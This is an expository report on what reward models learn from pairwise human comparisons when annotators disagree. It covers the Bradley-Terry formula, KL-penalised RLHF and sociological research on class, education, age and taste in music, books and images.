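# Whose taste a reward model learns when audiences disagree

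## How a reward model is trained, and three kinds of disagreement

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another AI system, such as an answer, a short story or an image, by predicting how much people will like it compared with other outputs. Developers use reward models when they cannot write down what they want. For example, nobody has a definition of good prose that a program could check, but most readers can say which of two passages they prefer. Developers collect many such choices, fit the reward model to them, and then train a language or image model to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

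People called annotators choose the better of two outputs, and each choice is a pairwise comparison. The finished score reflects the annotators' shared taste when they like the same things. But if some like ornate prose and others dislike it, both the score and the resulting writing depend on whom the developer asked and how the developer combined their answers.

### From choices to scores

OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early language model that followed instructions, is the standard example. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the roughly 33,000 prompts in the dataset yielded several hundred thousand comparisons.

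To get from comparisons to scores, a developer needs a rule that connects the two. The most common one, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

Here $r(x)$ is the score of output $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a single score means nothing on its own.

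Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952 for taste tests, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used the same idea for chess in 1929. In *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, Bradley (1953) explained that comparing pairs is useful because tasters tire quickly and use rating scales differently. One taster spreads marks over the whole range while another stays within a small part of it. Two food researchers whom Bradley quoted called the numerical scale a "rubber yardstick". *UniCreative* (2026) makes a similar case for creative-writing models, objecting that a mark of "8/10" is ambiguous without a fixed reference. Pairwise comparison removes differences in how people use a scale, but people still differ in what they like.

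The reward model itself usually starts as a pretrained language model. Developers remove its final layer, which predicts the next word, and substitute one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which for each comparison is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

The loss is 0.29 if the network gave the chosen passage a 75% chance of winning, and 1.39 if it gave that passage only a 25% chance. Each training step pushes the chosen passage's score up and the rejected passage's score down. The push is proportional to the probability the network gave the rejected passage, so surprising choices change the scores more than expected ones.

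Suppose 100 annotators judge the same pair and 75 choose $x$. Training on their choices raises $x$'s score relative to the other output's, and training on the other 25 choices lowers it. These effects balance when the model predicts a 75% chance that an annotator will choose $x$, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 points between the scores. The gap therefore reflects the size of the majority. Because the network computes scores from the text of each output, it can also score passages that no annotator has seen.

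### From scores to a trained model

The simplest way to use the score is to generate several images for one prompt and keep the one that scores highest, which needs no further training. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) covers both this method and the more common one, reinforcement learning, which uses the scores to train the model to produce more outputs like those that scored well.

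A model that chases the score without limit tends to find outputs that exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the same model before this stage of training:

$$\text{expected score} - \tau \times \text{distance from the reference model}$$

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution, in which the best model's probability for each output is the original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\tau}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

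Under a weak penalty, a preference that three people in four hold becomes something the model follows almost always. Suppose the original model was equally likely to write either passage in the pair that split annotators 75 to 25. With $\tau = 1$, the trained model writes the more popular passage three times as often, which matches the annotators. With a weaker penalty of $\tau = 0.1$, the ratio is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to one.

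Image models go through the same process. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains one of its reward models on millions of pairwise votes by people using image generators with their own prompts. Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. Its derivation also uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so it makes the same key assumption.

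### One taste plus random error

The formula has a term for each of the two outputs but none for the annotator, so the predicted probability is the same whoever makes the comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity "hidden context", meaning information that affects the choice but that the reward model never receives. The usual result is a pooled reward model, a single model fitted to everyone's comparisons regardless of who made them. If 25 of 100 annotators disagree with the majority, such a model can only treat their disagreement as noise around a common ranking.

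In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each item produces a sensation that varies around a fixed point, and that a person comparing two items reports which sensation was stronger. Bradley (1982) notes in *Paired Comparisons* that Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model give very similar results in practice. The variation can also be interpreted as differences between people instead of within one person, but the model still assumes that people scatter around a single central point for each item, so it describes two camps poorly.

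Statisticians have a standard refinement for annotators who differ: they give each annotator a reliability number $\beta$ and write the probability that the annotator prefers $x$ to $y$ as $\sigma(\beta(r(x) - r(y)))$. An annotator with a high $\beta$ follows the common ranking closely, and one with a $\beta$ near zero chooses almost at random. Several of the methods compared in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) work this way and give less weight to annotators whose choices look random.

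But reliability is different from taste. Some careful readers consistently prefer the style that most others reject. If $\beta$ must be positive, the formula fits such a reader best with a value near zero, which is also the value that fits someone who clicks without reading. A negative $\beta$ would reverse the reader's predicted choice on every pair, including pairs where one passage is full of mistakes and everyone would choose the other.

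### Random error, unrelated tastes and opposed tastes

A slightly richer formula separates what the single score runs together. Let $f(x)$ list some features of a passage, say its ornament and its humour, and let $\theta_i$ be the weights that annotator $i$ puts on them:

$$P_i(x \text{ beats } y) = \sigma\big(\theta_i \cdot (f(x) - f(y))\big)$$

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) contains a model of this kind, with separate weights for each annotator. In such a model, disagreement can arise in three ways.

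**Random error** is disagreement between people who have the same weights. The formula gives only the probability of each choice, so these people can still choose differently, perhaps because one was tired, in a hurry, or found the passages almost equally good. The same person might choose differently tomorrow, but with enough judgments the errors average out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that disagreement is mostly random when annotators understand the question in the same way, hold stable views on it, and use an interface that does not distort their answers.

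People who compare outputs often disagree, even in favourable conditions. InstructGPT's trained contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which describes an earlier OpenAI project, reports that the researchers agreed about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four samples, even though they understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent. Neither figure measures how much of the disagreement was error.

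Error is not always harmless, either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets leaned in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Those annotators were judging harm, not style, but in both cases errors that lean one way do not cancel out, however many people a developer asks.

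**Unrelated tastes** look similar from outside but have a different cause. One reader might care only about humour and another only about rhythm. Both would repeat their choices if asked again. But if funny passages are no more rhythmic than others, one reader's choices don't help predict the other's. In the formula, their weights are at right angles. Collecting more judgments shows each reader's taste more clearly but doesn't make the two readers agree more often.

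Researchers often group differences in personal taste with error. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits preferences into several shared parts and one leftover term, labeled "noise & personal preference". That is reasonable in a study of shared taste, but it puts a careless reader's mistakes and a careful reader's unusual taste in the same term.

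**Opposed tastes** are those where a feature that attracts one person puts another off. The two people's weights point in opposite directions, at least on balance, so one person's choice helps predict that the other will choose the opposite. Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper contains an example. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three different diets and compared each pair of diets five times. One judge chose the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, while the other chose it in seven, more often than either of the other diets.

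The judges' pooled votes for the three diets were 8, 12 and 10. A test on these totals gave a chi-square value of 1.07, far below the 6 or so normally needed to conclude that the diets differed. A separate test for disagreement between the judges gave about 8.5. Both values are rough because there were so few tastings, but Bradley concluded that the judges had different preferences, which did not show in the pooled votes.

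Bradley could run the second test because the record showed which judge made each choice. Without that information, the three kinds of disagreement can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose 100 people judge one pair of passages and 50 pick the ornate one. They may all have been guessing, each may have followed a private criterion, or half may love ornament and half hate it. The anonymous votes would be the same in each case. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related formal result: when annotators differ and the data consist only of pairwise choices, no finite dataset is enough to determine the mix of preferences behind those choices.

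### The plain and the ornate passage

The rest of this report uses one simple example. Annotators see pairs of passages with the same content, one in plain prose and one in ornate prose. The passages appear side by side in random order, so a habit of clicking on one side can't be mistaken for a preference for one style. Each annotator belongs either to group A, whose members pick the ornate passage 80% of the time, or to group B, whose members pick it 30% of the time. These rates are the same for every member and every pair, and no annotator's choice influences another's.

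The example contains both random error and opposed tastes. People within a group do not always agree, since members of group A sometimes choose the plain passage and members of group B sometimes choose the ornate one. The two groups also have opposed tastes, because ornament makes a passage more likely to win in group A and less likely to win in group B.

### Why taste is harder than factual accuracy

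When annotators disagree over a fact, the developer can check who is right, which is not possible when they disagree over taste. One pair in the survey by Liu and colleagues consists of two answers to a question about who is president of South Africa, one naming Jacob Zuma and the other Cyril Ramaphosa. If two groups of annotators split over this pair, the developer can look up who holds the office and correct or discard the mistaken group's choices. Annotators do make such mistakes, for instance by rewarding a confident answer that is wrong.

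No reference work shows whether group A or group B is right about ornate prose. *StoryAlign* (2026), a paper on reward models for fiction, contrasts writing, which has no standard solution, with mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. If group B grew enough to become the majority, that would not show that group A was wrong.

A developer could try to supply the missing standard by writing down criteria for good prose. Spangher and colleagues tested how much of human preference written criteria capture, using 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts. Criteria captured at least 85% of the preference the researchers could predict in programming, mathematics, journalism and law, but between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Better criteria might narrow that gap, but they would not settle the dispute between the groups, because somebody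 would still have to decide whether to reward ornament or restraint.

The same difficulty affects tests of reward models. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests them on 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length. It reports a 42-point drop in accuracy and concludes that current training mainly teaches reward models to detect errors. That may well be correct, but "accuracy" here means agreement with the preferences that the benchmark's makers recorded. A reward model that had faithfully learned another audience's taste would also lose points.

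## What sociology finds about class, education, genre and taste

In the example of the plain and the ornate passage, we know who belongs to group A and who to group B. Real annotators don't come with these labels, so anyone who builds a preference dataset has to guess which facts about people correlate with their taste, and record those. Sociologists have studied this question since the 1960s. Most of their surveys are about music, because respondents can quickly say which genres on a list they like, and there is less evidence about books.

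### Taste as a mirror of social position

The best-known theory comes from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, whose book *Distinction* (1979) drew on surveys of 1,217 people in France during the 1960s. Bourdieu described social position by two resources. Economic capital is mainly income and wealth, and cultural capital is the education, knowledge and manners that let a person recognise and display approved taste. A university teacher and a factory owner may both have high social status, but the teacher has more cultural capital and the owner more economic capital. Bourdieu argued that their tastes differ as a result.

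Bourdieu's main tool was correspondence analysis, which turns a table of survey answers into a map where two answers lie close together if the same people tend to give them. He found that the map of tastes resembled the map of social positions, a claim sociologists call the homology thesis. *The Global Omnivore* (Leguina, Widdop and Tampubolon, 2016) gives the usual version, in which people in higher positions prefer highbrow music and reject lowbrow music, while people in lower positions do the reverse. Taken literally, this describes communities with opposed tastes, since a developer who knew what one class likes would also know what the other dislikes.

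Bourdieu also offered an explanation for why one group's approval can put another group off. *The Riddle of Literary Quality* (van Dalen-Oskam, 2023) describes his view that publishing is divided between two poles. Authors at one pole write for a large public and earn money, while authors at the other write for fellow writers, critics and teachers and earn prestige. At the prestigious pole, high sales make a book suspect, and the avant-garde drops its own techniques when popular authors adopt them. Two groups can therefore stay opposed for decades while the features they disagree about keep changing.

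A map of this kind shows which tastes and positions go together, but it gives no single figure for how well one predicts the other. Bourdieu also expected the details to differ between countries and periods. Later researchers tested the thesis elsewhere, and their results were less clear-cut.

### People who like both opera and country music

*Changing Highbrow Taste* (Peterson and Kern, 1996) compared US national surveys from 1982 and 1992, with 11,321 respondents in total. It classed people as highbrow if they liked both classical music and opera and named one of the two as their favourite. Only 354 people qualified. It then counted how many of five lowbrow genres (country, bluegrass, gospel, rock and blues) each person liked.

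The homology thesis predicts that highbrows will reject most of these genres. In 1982 they liked 1.74 of the five on average, barely fewer than other people, who liked 1.80. By 1992 highbrows liked more of the five than others did, 2.23 against 2.07. The 1992 survey also had a longer list of 17 non-elite genres, of which highbrows liked 7.49 and others 4.84. Only 13 of the 354 highbrows liked no popular genre. Sociologists call people with such broad tastes cultural omnivores, and people who like only one or a few popular genres univores.

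Some of the change came from younger highbrows replacing older ones. Someone born 20 years later liked about 0.4 more lowbrow genres, other things being equal. Highbrows of all ages also came to like a further 0.44 lowbrow genres over the decade.

These results are weaker evidence about social class than people often assume, because Peterson and Kern defined highbrows by their taste and so compared opera lovers with everyone else. The opera lovers had about two more years of schooling, but birth year, survey year, sex, race, income, schooling and size of community together explained only 6% of the variation in how many lowbrow genres they liked. For the other respondents, the same factors explained 6% of the variation for lowbrow genres and 16% for middlebrow ones, such as Broadway musicals.

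A second problem is that researchers mean different things by "omnivore". De Vries and Reeves (2021), in *What Does it Mean to be a Cultural Omnivore?*, note that more than two decades of research have not settled the debate. Some count the genres a person likes, while others look for a mixture of prestigious and popular ones. Someone who likes ten kinds of rock and nothing else is an omnivore only by the first measure.

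Tak Wing Chan and John Goldthorpe used a nationally representative 2001 survey of adults aged 20 to 64 in England. They separated class, which concerns a person's job, from status, or social standing, and found that status and education predicted cultural consumption better than class did. *Social stratification of cultural consumption across three domains* (Chan, 2010) sets out the rival theories they tested: homology, the omnivore thesis, and "individualisation", which holds that taste no longer depends on social position at all.

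None of the three fitted well. According to CultureCase's *Most people do not have eclectic music tastes* (2014), a summary from King's College London, univores were the majority at every level of society. Status significantly affected who was an omnivore, but Chan and Goldthorpe wrote that its effect was not "overwhelmingly strong". They measured what people listened to and attended, which depends on money, free time and distance from a concert hall as well as on taste.

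Other researchers have found sharper class differences. Pacific Standard's *Musical Tastes Mirror Class Divides* reports that, in a survey of 1,595 people in Toronto and Vancouver, the sociologist Gerry Veenstra found a clear divide between the music that educated, upper-class people liked and the music that others liked.

### Age divides genres more than class does

*Musical distinctions in England* (Leguina, 2015) bears more directly on the question of opposed communities, because it looks at which genres people liked and disliked as well as how many. It analysed 1,269 adults' answers to questions about eight genres and sorted the respondents into four groups.

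| Share of sample | Likes | Dislikes or is neutral about | Mostly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.8% | Classical, country | Dislikes urban, electronic, rock | Over 35, women, low or intermediate education |
| 20.5% | Electronic, urban, some rock and world music | Dislikes classical, country | Aged 25–34, working class, secondary or post-secondary education |
| 24.3% | Rock, jazz, classical, world music | More tolerant of heavy metal than others | Aged 36–54, men, highest education and class |
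| 13.3% | No strong likes | Neutral about urban, electronic, rock | Over 55, low education, working class |

The first two groups have nearly opposite tastes and together make up 62% of the sample. Neither is an elite. They differ mainly in age, then in education, so a developer who recorded only occupation or income would miss much of the difference between them. The best-educated people mostly belong to the third group, whose broad taste fits the omnivore thesis.

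Leguina also tried to predict how many genres each person liked and disliked. Education, class, sex and age together explained 10% of the variation in likes and 6% in dislikes. Age had no significant effect on either number, although it was the main factor dividing people by which genres they liked. People with opposed tastes can have the same count, since a person who likes only classical and country and one who likes only urban and electronic both score two.

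Age also matters outside England. *Multidimensional Facets of Cultural Distinction in the Music Domain* (Leguina Ruzzi, 2015), by the same author, analysed surveys from Austria, England, Chile, Finland, Israel and Serbia. Age was the main dividing line, with popular music associated with younger people and classical or traditional music with older people. Education and class reinforced this divide.

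### What people reject

Bourdieu thought that people express taste above all by refusing things. Bethany Bryson tested this in *Anything But Heavy Metal* (1996), using the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. According to Pacific Standard's *What the Music You Hate Says About You*, the 1993 survey asked 1,606 people whether they liked, disliked or had mixed feelings about each of 18 musical styles.

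Bryson found that more educated people disliked fewer genres, the opposite of what Bourdieu's theory predicts. But tolerant listeners were most likely to reject rap, heavy metal, country and gospel, the genres whose fans had the least education. She also found that people with more racist attitudes were more likely to dislike genres with disproportionately non-white audiences. She argued that people reject music partly to keep their distance from those they imagine listening to it.

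In the same survey, musical taste differed strongly by race and region. Among African Americans, 56% liked gospel very much, compared with 29% of white Southerners and 13% of other white Americans. The figures for country music were 5%, 36% and 23%. These gaps are much larger than most education effects in this literature. They also depend on the genre, so they would not appear in a dataset without gospel or country.

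Dislikes also change. Omar Lizardo and Sara Skiles repeated the survey in 2012. CultureCase's *Changing patterns of musical tastes* (2016) reports that Americans had become less likely to dislike most kinds of music, above all rap and heavy metal. Pacific Standard reports that the genres that had become less popular were those with disproportionately white, rural and Southern audiences.

In the newest replication, *The Forward March of Categorical Tolerance in the United States*, Lizardo (2026) surveyed 2,367 American adults online in 2021, 2023 and 2025. Of these, 19.6% disliked none of the 12 genres listed. A shorter list makes it easier to dislike nothing, so Lizardo compared the 2012 and 2025 surveys on the 11 genres they shared. He also used a model that separates people who refuse to dislike anything from people whose dislikes happened not to be on the list. The estimated share of refusers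 rose from about 15% to just under 19%.

Among people willing to express dislikes, those who were older, white or politically conservative disliked more genres. Education had a small effect that was not statistically significant. Lizardo concludes that politics now predicts the number of dislikes more reliably than education does, a reversal since the 1990s. But people with doctorates or professional degrees were unusually likely to dislike nothing, which may mean that openness has become a way to display high status.

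Country was the second most disliked genre among Americans surveyed on Prolific, a platform where researchers pay people to take part in studies. It was among the least disliked in the 2025 sample, which Lizardo matched to the US census by age, gender, ethnicity and region. The platform may not be the cause, because the samples were taken at least two years apart and one of the Prolific surveys deliberately included extra people with advanced degrees. Even so, people in the two samples differed considerably in which audience's music they rejected, which matters to anyone who recruits annotators online.

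People who refuse to name dislikes may still have preferences. Lizardo cites Finnish research by Taru Lindblom suggesting that many of them are ambivalent or reluctant to take a stand. In a pairwise comparison they have to choose, and they might choose the plain passage every time. Comparisons alone also do not reveal dislike, because a person who loves both passages and a person who hates both can make identical choices.

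### Genres and the works within them

A genre label covers very different artists. Someone who says they like rap may mean Kendrick Lamar, who won a Pulitzer Prize, or Insane Clown Posse, whom critics do not admire. *The social positions of taste between and within music genres* (Nault, Baumann and colleagues, 2021) therefore surveyed 1,821 American adults on 20 genres and on 35 artists from five of those genres.

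To avoid circular reasoning, the researchers measured prestige separately from who liked what. They asked a separate group of 500 people how "artistically respected" each genre and artist was in general, whatever their own taste. They also checked the artists against critics' scores, Grammy awards and lists of great albums. They then chose three artists with high prestige, one in the middle and three with low prestige from each of the five genres.

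Counting the genres people liked gave the usual omnivore result. Each step up a seven-point education scale was associated with liking 0.27 more genres, and people with the most childhood exposure to the arts liked about three more genres than people with the least. Counting artists instead reversed the association with education, and each step up the scale went with liking 0.33 fewer artists.

Which artists and genres people liked also depended on cultural capital. Someone with a high-school education and no childhood exposure to the arts had a 10% chance of clearly preferring prestigious genres, compared with 34% for someone with a graduate degree and frequent exposure. The person with the graduate degree and frequent exposure had a 60% chance of clearly preferring prestigious artists.

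Nault and colleagues defined omnivores as people whose likes were balanced between high and low prestige for both genres and artists. Omnivores made up 40% of the sample and ranked in the middle on education, with an average score of 4.1. "Snobs", who preferred prestigious genres and artists, made up 10% and averaged 4.9. People who were balanced about genres and snobbish about artists, or the reverse, averaged 4.6.

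The researchers measured balance by subtracting the number of low-prestige likes from the number of high-prestige likes, and counted people who scored near zero as omnivores. A person who likes almost nothing also scores near zero, so the omnivores include some people with narrow tastes. This weakens the finding about where omnivores stand, but not the finding that education has opposite effects on the number of genres and the number of artists a person likes.

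Childress, Baumann and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to films and television in *Genres, Objects, and the Contemporary Expression of Higher-Status Tastes*. They found that higher-status people were more inclusive about genres and more exclusive about particular works. They linked breadth across genres to family upbringing and selectiveness about works to formal schooling. This is not an independent replication of the music study, because the same four researchers used the same sample of 1,821 people.

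Earlier British evidence supports the same conclusion, though. Mike Savage and Modesto Gayo asked people about eight genres and eight specific pieces of music. CultureCase's *Exploding the myth of the musical omnivore* (2015) reports that they found six groups of listeners, each marked by its dislikes as much as its likes, and that the real division was between experts and non-experts. According to Pacific Standard's *Cultural Divide Persists as Musical Tastes Shift*, one group that at first looked like omnivores liked six of the eight pieces, all except those by Eminem and Britney Spears, but had no interest in most pop music.

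For a dataset of prose, this suggests that asking annotators whether they like fantasy or literary fiction is not enough. Two people who both say they like fantasy may want different books, and their reactions to a few particular passages would show the difference.

### Grouping people by what they disagree about

Researchers usually group people with similar likes. In 2011 the sociologist Amir Goldberg proposed relational class analysis, which instead groups people who organise a field in the same way, even if their likes are reversed. An opera lover who despises country music and a country fan who despises opera have opposite tastes, but both treat the choice between the genres as important. A third person may not connect the two genres at all.

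Suppose three people rate three genres from 0 to 1:

| | Opera | Jazz | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Carol | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If a researcher simply compares ratings, Anna is closer to Carol, with an average difference of 0.58, than to Ben, with 0.83. Goldberg's method compares the gaps between genres. Let $\Delta_i^{kl}$ be person $i$'s rating of genre $k$ minus the same person's rating of genre $l$. For two people $i$ and $j$ and a list of $K$ genres, the score is

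$$R_{ij} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{k<l} \lambda_{ij}^{kl} \Big(1 - \big|\,|\Delta_i^{kl}| - |\Delta_j^{kl}|\,\big|\Big)$$

The expression in large brackets is 1 when both people see the same size gap between two genres, and smaller when one sees a wide gap and the other a narrow one. The factor $\lambda$ is $-1$ if the two people rank the genres in opposite orders and $+1$ otherwise. The formula averages the results over all pairs of genres.

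Anna's and Ben's ratings have the same gaps between genres but in opposite directions, so their score is $-1$. Anna and Carol score about $-0.17$ because, although both love opera, Carol's ratings set jazz apart from the other two genres and Anna's do not.

The method then continues in three steps:

1. It sets scores to zero if they could easily be due to chance.
2. It drops the minus signs from the rest, so that Anna and Ben now have the strongest possible tie.
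3. It treats people as points in a network, joined by these ties, and divides the network into groups whose members have strong ties to one another.

Goldberg applied the method to Americans' musical tastes and found three groups, each with its own logic of which tastes go together and which are opposed. This complicates the omnivore debate, because an average over the whole population mixes three ways of dividing up music. A trait such as education could matter a great deal in one group and little in another.

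Goldberg's groups can each contain people with opposite preferences, so they are not taste communities. A developer who trained a separate reward model on each group would put Anna and Ben together, and their choices would cancel out. The score is more useful here before its minus signs are removed, because a strongly negative value suggests opposed tastes and a value near zero suggests unrelated ones. To calculate it, the developer needs everyone's judgments of the same items and a record of who made each judgment.

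### Readers and novels

For the 2013 Dutch National Reader Survey, Van Dalen-Oskam's team chose 401 recent novels, mostly bestsellers and books that people often borrowed from libraries. The 13,784 readers who completed the questionnaire ticked the novels they had read and rated a random selection of up to seven at a time, from 1 to 7 for how good they were and again for how literary. The team left "literary" undefined because it wanted to learn what readers meant by it.

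Readers agreed about literary quality more than the project's researchers had expected, and they rated novels from genres such as romance lower than novels that publishers sold as literature. They saw only authors and titles, without covers or genre labels. Genre may still have influenced them, since they had presumably seen the covers when they read the books, but they could also have been responding to the writing. To separate the two, researchers would have to show different readers the same text under different labels.

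The agreement may also partly reflect who answered. More than 70% of respondents had higher vocational or university education, and about 72% were women. Those who read fiction read an average of 28.5 books a year, compared with about 15 for Dutch people in general in another study. The survey had no question about class or ethnicity, so it cannot show whether either divides readers.

The project also tested a common idea, proposed by two German scholars, that some readers look for an aesthetic experience while others want to identify with characters, relax or learn about other worlds. Among 501 people in a representative panel, 84% strongly agreed that they wanted a novel to sweep them away, and only 30% said they read to be challenged intellectually. But people who agreed with the statements about aesthetic reading mostly agreed with the statements about other reasons for reading too. Literary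 readers seem to want something in addition to what other readers want, much as omnivores add genres.

People may agree more about how literary a book is than about whether they enjoyed it, because many know which books have prestige even if they don't like them. They also have a reason to claim prestigious tastes. In a Danish survey experiment covering music, food, performing arts, leisure, sport and literature, Larsen and Jæger (2026) found that respondents thought more highly of people whose tastes included more prestigious items. An annotator who wants to make a good impression might choose the passage that seems more literary over the one they would rather read.

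Readers' enjoyment looks far less uniform. In *Are some books better than others?*, Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025) analysed 566,121 ratings that 67,012 Goodreads users gave to 49,674 books. Differences between books accounted for 3.5% of the variation in ratings, and differences between readers for 30.3%. They conclude that readers matter over eight times as much as books, and recommend "extreme perspectivism" about how enjoyable books are.

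The 30.3% reflects how generously each reader rates books on average, a difference that pairwise comparison removes. Differences in taste, where two readers prefer different books from the same pair, are in the remaining 66%, along with random error.

The figures can be converted into an estimate of how often two readers would prefer the same book. Without the differences in generosity, books account for $3.5/(3.5 + 66.2)$, or about 5%, of the variation. This is also the correlation $\rho$ between two readers' preferences over pairs of books. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the two readers prefer the same book with probability

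$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi} \approx 0.52,$$

barely above the 50% expected by chance. The estimate is rough, and probably too low for most datasets of AI outputs. Goodreads users choose which books to read, usually expecting to like them, and can rate books they never finished or even opened. Published novels also contain few of the errors that nearly everyone dislikes.

Shared interest in a genre did little to increase agreement. When Rosenbusch and Korthals kept only ratings by people who had already liked at least two similar books, the share due to books rose from 3.5% to 3.9%. Experience made more difference. Among 5,464 users who had rated more than ten books and written more than five reviews, the share was 7.7%, or about 53% agreement by the same conversion. Experienced readers thus agree slightly more, but this doesn't establish whether their taste should count for more,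 or whether experts and general readers want the same things from AI-generated text.

### Which facts to record

Age and education are the safest traits to record because their effects recur across countries and they affect which things people like, even where they barely affect how many. Race, region and politics can matter as much or more in some fields, at least in the United States. Occupation and income add less once education is known. For prose, reading experience is also worth recording because it is the only trait that clearly raised agreement in the Goodreads data.

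Personality may explain some differences in taste that social background does not. CultureCase's *The social and political profile of cultural omnivores* (2025) summarises British data from 2005 to 2011 in which omnivores were more open to new experiences, more trusting and more willing to take risks, even after the researcher controlled for age, ethnicity, education, income and class. *The geography of music preferences* cites similar findings, including that people who strongly prefer classical music, opera or jazz tend to be more curious and creative.

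None of these traits comes close to identifying a person's taste. The American snobs and omnivores differed by 0.8 points in average education, but scores within each group typically varied by about 1.4 points around the group's average. A developer who guessed each person's group from education alone, with a cut-off halfway between the two averages, would be right about 61% of the time.

Suppose education sorted annotators into groups A and B equally well, so that 39% of the people in each of the developer's groups belonged in the other. If true members of A pick the ornate passage 80% of the time and true members of B pick it 30% of the time, the developer's group A would pick it $0.61 \times 80 + 0.39 \times 30 = 60.5\%$ of the time, and the developer's group B 49.5%. A real difference of 50 points would look like 11 points, and the developer might conclude that the annotators mostly agree.

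Developers should therefore rely mainly on direct evidence of taste. Preferences for single works seem to separate people by education better than preferences for genres do, since studies of artists and pieces found selective tastes that genre lists had hidden. Genres are still a quick way to find divisions by age. Dislikes are most useful for spotting opposed tastes, because they distinguish someone who rejects ornate prose from someone who likes plain prose a little more. However, around a fifth of Americans will not name any dislikes. No study in this literature compares all three measures on the same people, and most of the evidence is about music, so this ranking is tentative for prose. A developer can allow for this uncertainty by giving all annotators some of the same pairs of passages and asking separately whether they dislike either passage.

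## Studies in which groups prefer opposite things

To find out whether two groups want opposite things from the same item, researchers have to show it to both groups and record who gave each answer. Most surveys instead ask people what they like in general. The simplest experiments use computer-generated images, because a program can change one feature and keep the rest the same.

### Simple and complex patterns

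Psychologists have often reported that people like moderately complex images best. As complexity increases, average ratings rise and then fall, forming a curve called an inverted U. In *Liking versus Complexity*, Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016) tested whether individual people's ratings follow this curve.

The researchers generated 144 grey patterns by filling a square with circles, hexagons, squares or triangles of decreasing size. Thirty people, mostly young adults, saw each pattern for one second and rated from 1 to 9 how much they liked it. In a second session they rated how complex each pattern looked. The researchers rescaled the ratings so that generous and strict raters were comparable, then averaged over the four shapes, which left 36 liking scores per person.

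Averaged over all 30 people, liking followed the usual inverted U, peaking at medium complexity. The researchers then sorted people with k-means clustering, an algorithm that divides them into a chosen number of groups so that each person's scores are as close as possible to their group's average. They tried two to eight groups, and two gave the clearest separation. Liking fell as complexity rose in the group of 20 people (a correlation of −0.79) and rose with complexity in the group of ten (+0.87).

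Both groups' ratings of the patterns' complexity rose at about the same rate with the size of the compressed image file, an objective measure of complexity. The groups therefore seem to have differed in taste rather than perception.

Two straight lines average to another straight line, so the inverted U can only appear if the groups' curves bend. For example, the ten people's liking might rise mostly at the simple end of the range, while the other 20 people's liking falls mostly at the complex end. Patterns of medium complexity would then have the highest average liking, although neither group liked them best.

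The evidence for opposed preferences is stronger than the evidence for exactly two groups. The researchers considered only two or more groups, so they never tested whether one would be enough. If people were spread evenly between a love of simplicity and a love of complexity, the algorithm would still have split them into two halves with opposite averages. A statistical model with two groups fitted the ratings much better than a single inverted U, but the researchers had formed the groups from those same ratings, which gave the two-group model an advantage.

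The correlations are also based on group averages, so an individual's liking probably followed complexity less closely. Because people rated each pattern for liking only once, the experiment can't show whether the ten who liked complex patterns would still like them a week later. Güçlütürk and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory and don't claim to know what caused the difference between the groups.

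### Similar likes and opposite dislikes

Mather, Aleem and colleagues (2023), in *Social groups and polarization of aesthetic values from symmetry and complexity*, ran a larger experiment that varied symmetry as well as complexity. They recruited 106 people through Prolific. Their program coloured images in red, green and blue, with seven levels of complexity and seven of left-right symmetry, making 49 combinations. Participants rated a new set of 49 images in each of five rounds, from 1 (strong dislike) to 10 (strong liking).

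The researchers then looked at the features of each person's highest- and lowest-rated images. People's favourites were fairly similar, and most people liked high symmetry best. But some people most disliked images with little symmetry, while others most disliked images with a lot of it. Their dislikes were similarly divided over complexity.

To find out whether these splits divided people in the same way, the researchers chose five measures on which the sample had split in two and recorded each person's side on each one. Five two-way splits allow $2^5 = 32$ combinations. Of the 106 people, 70 (66%) fell into two small clusters of combinations, which the researchers called islands. If the splits were unrelated, people would have been scattered across many of the 32 combinations.

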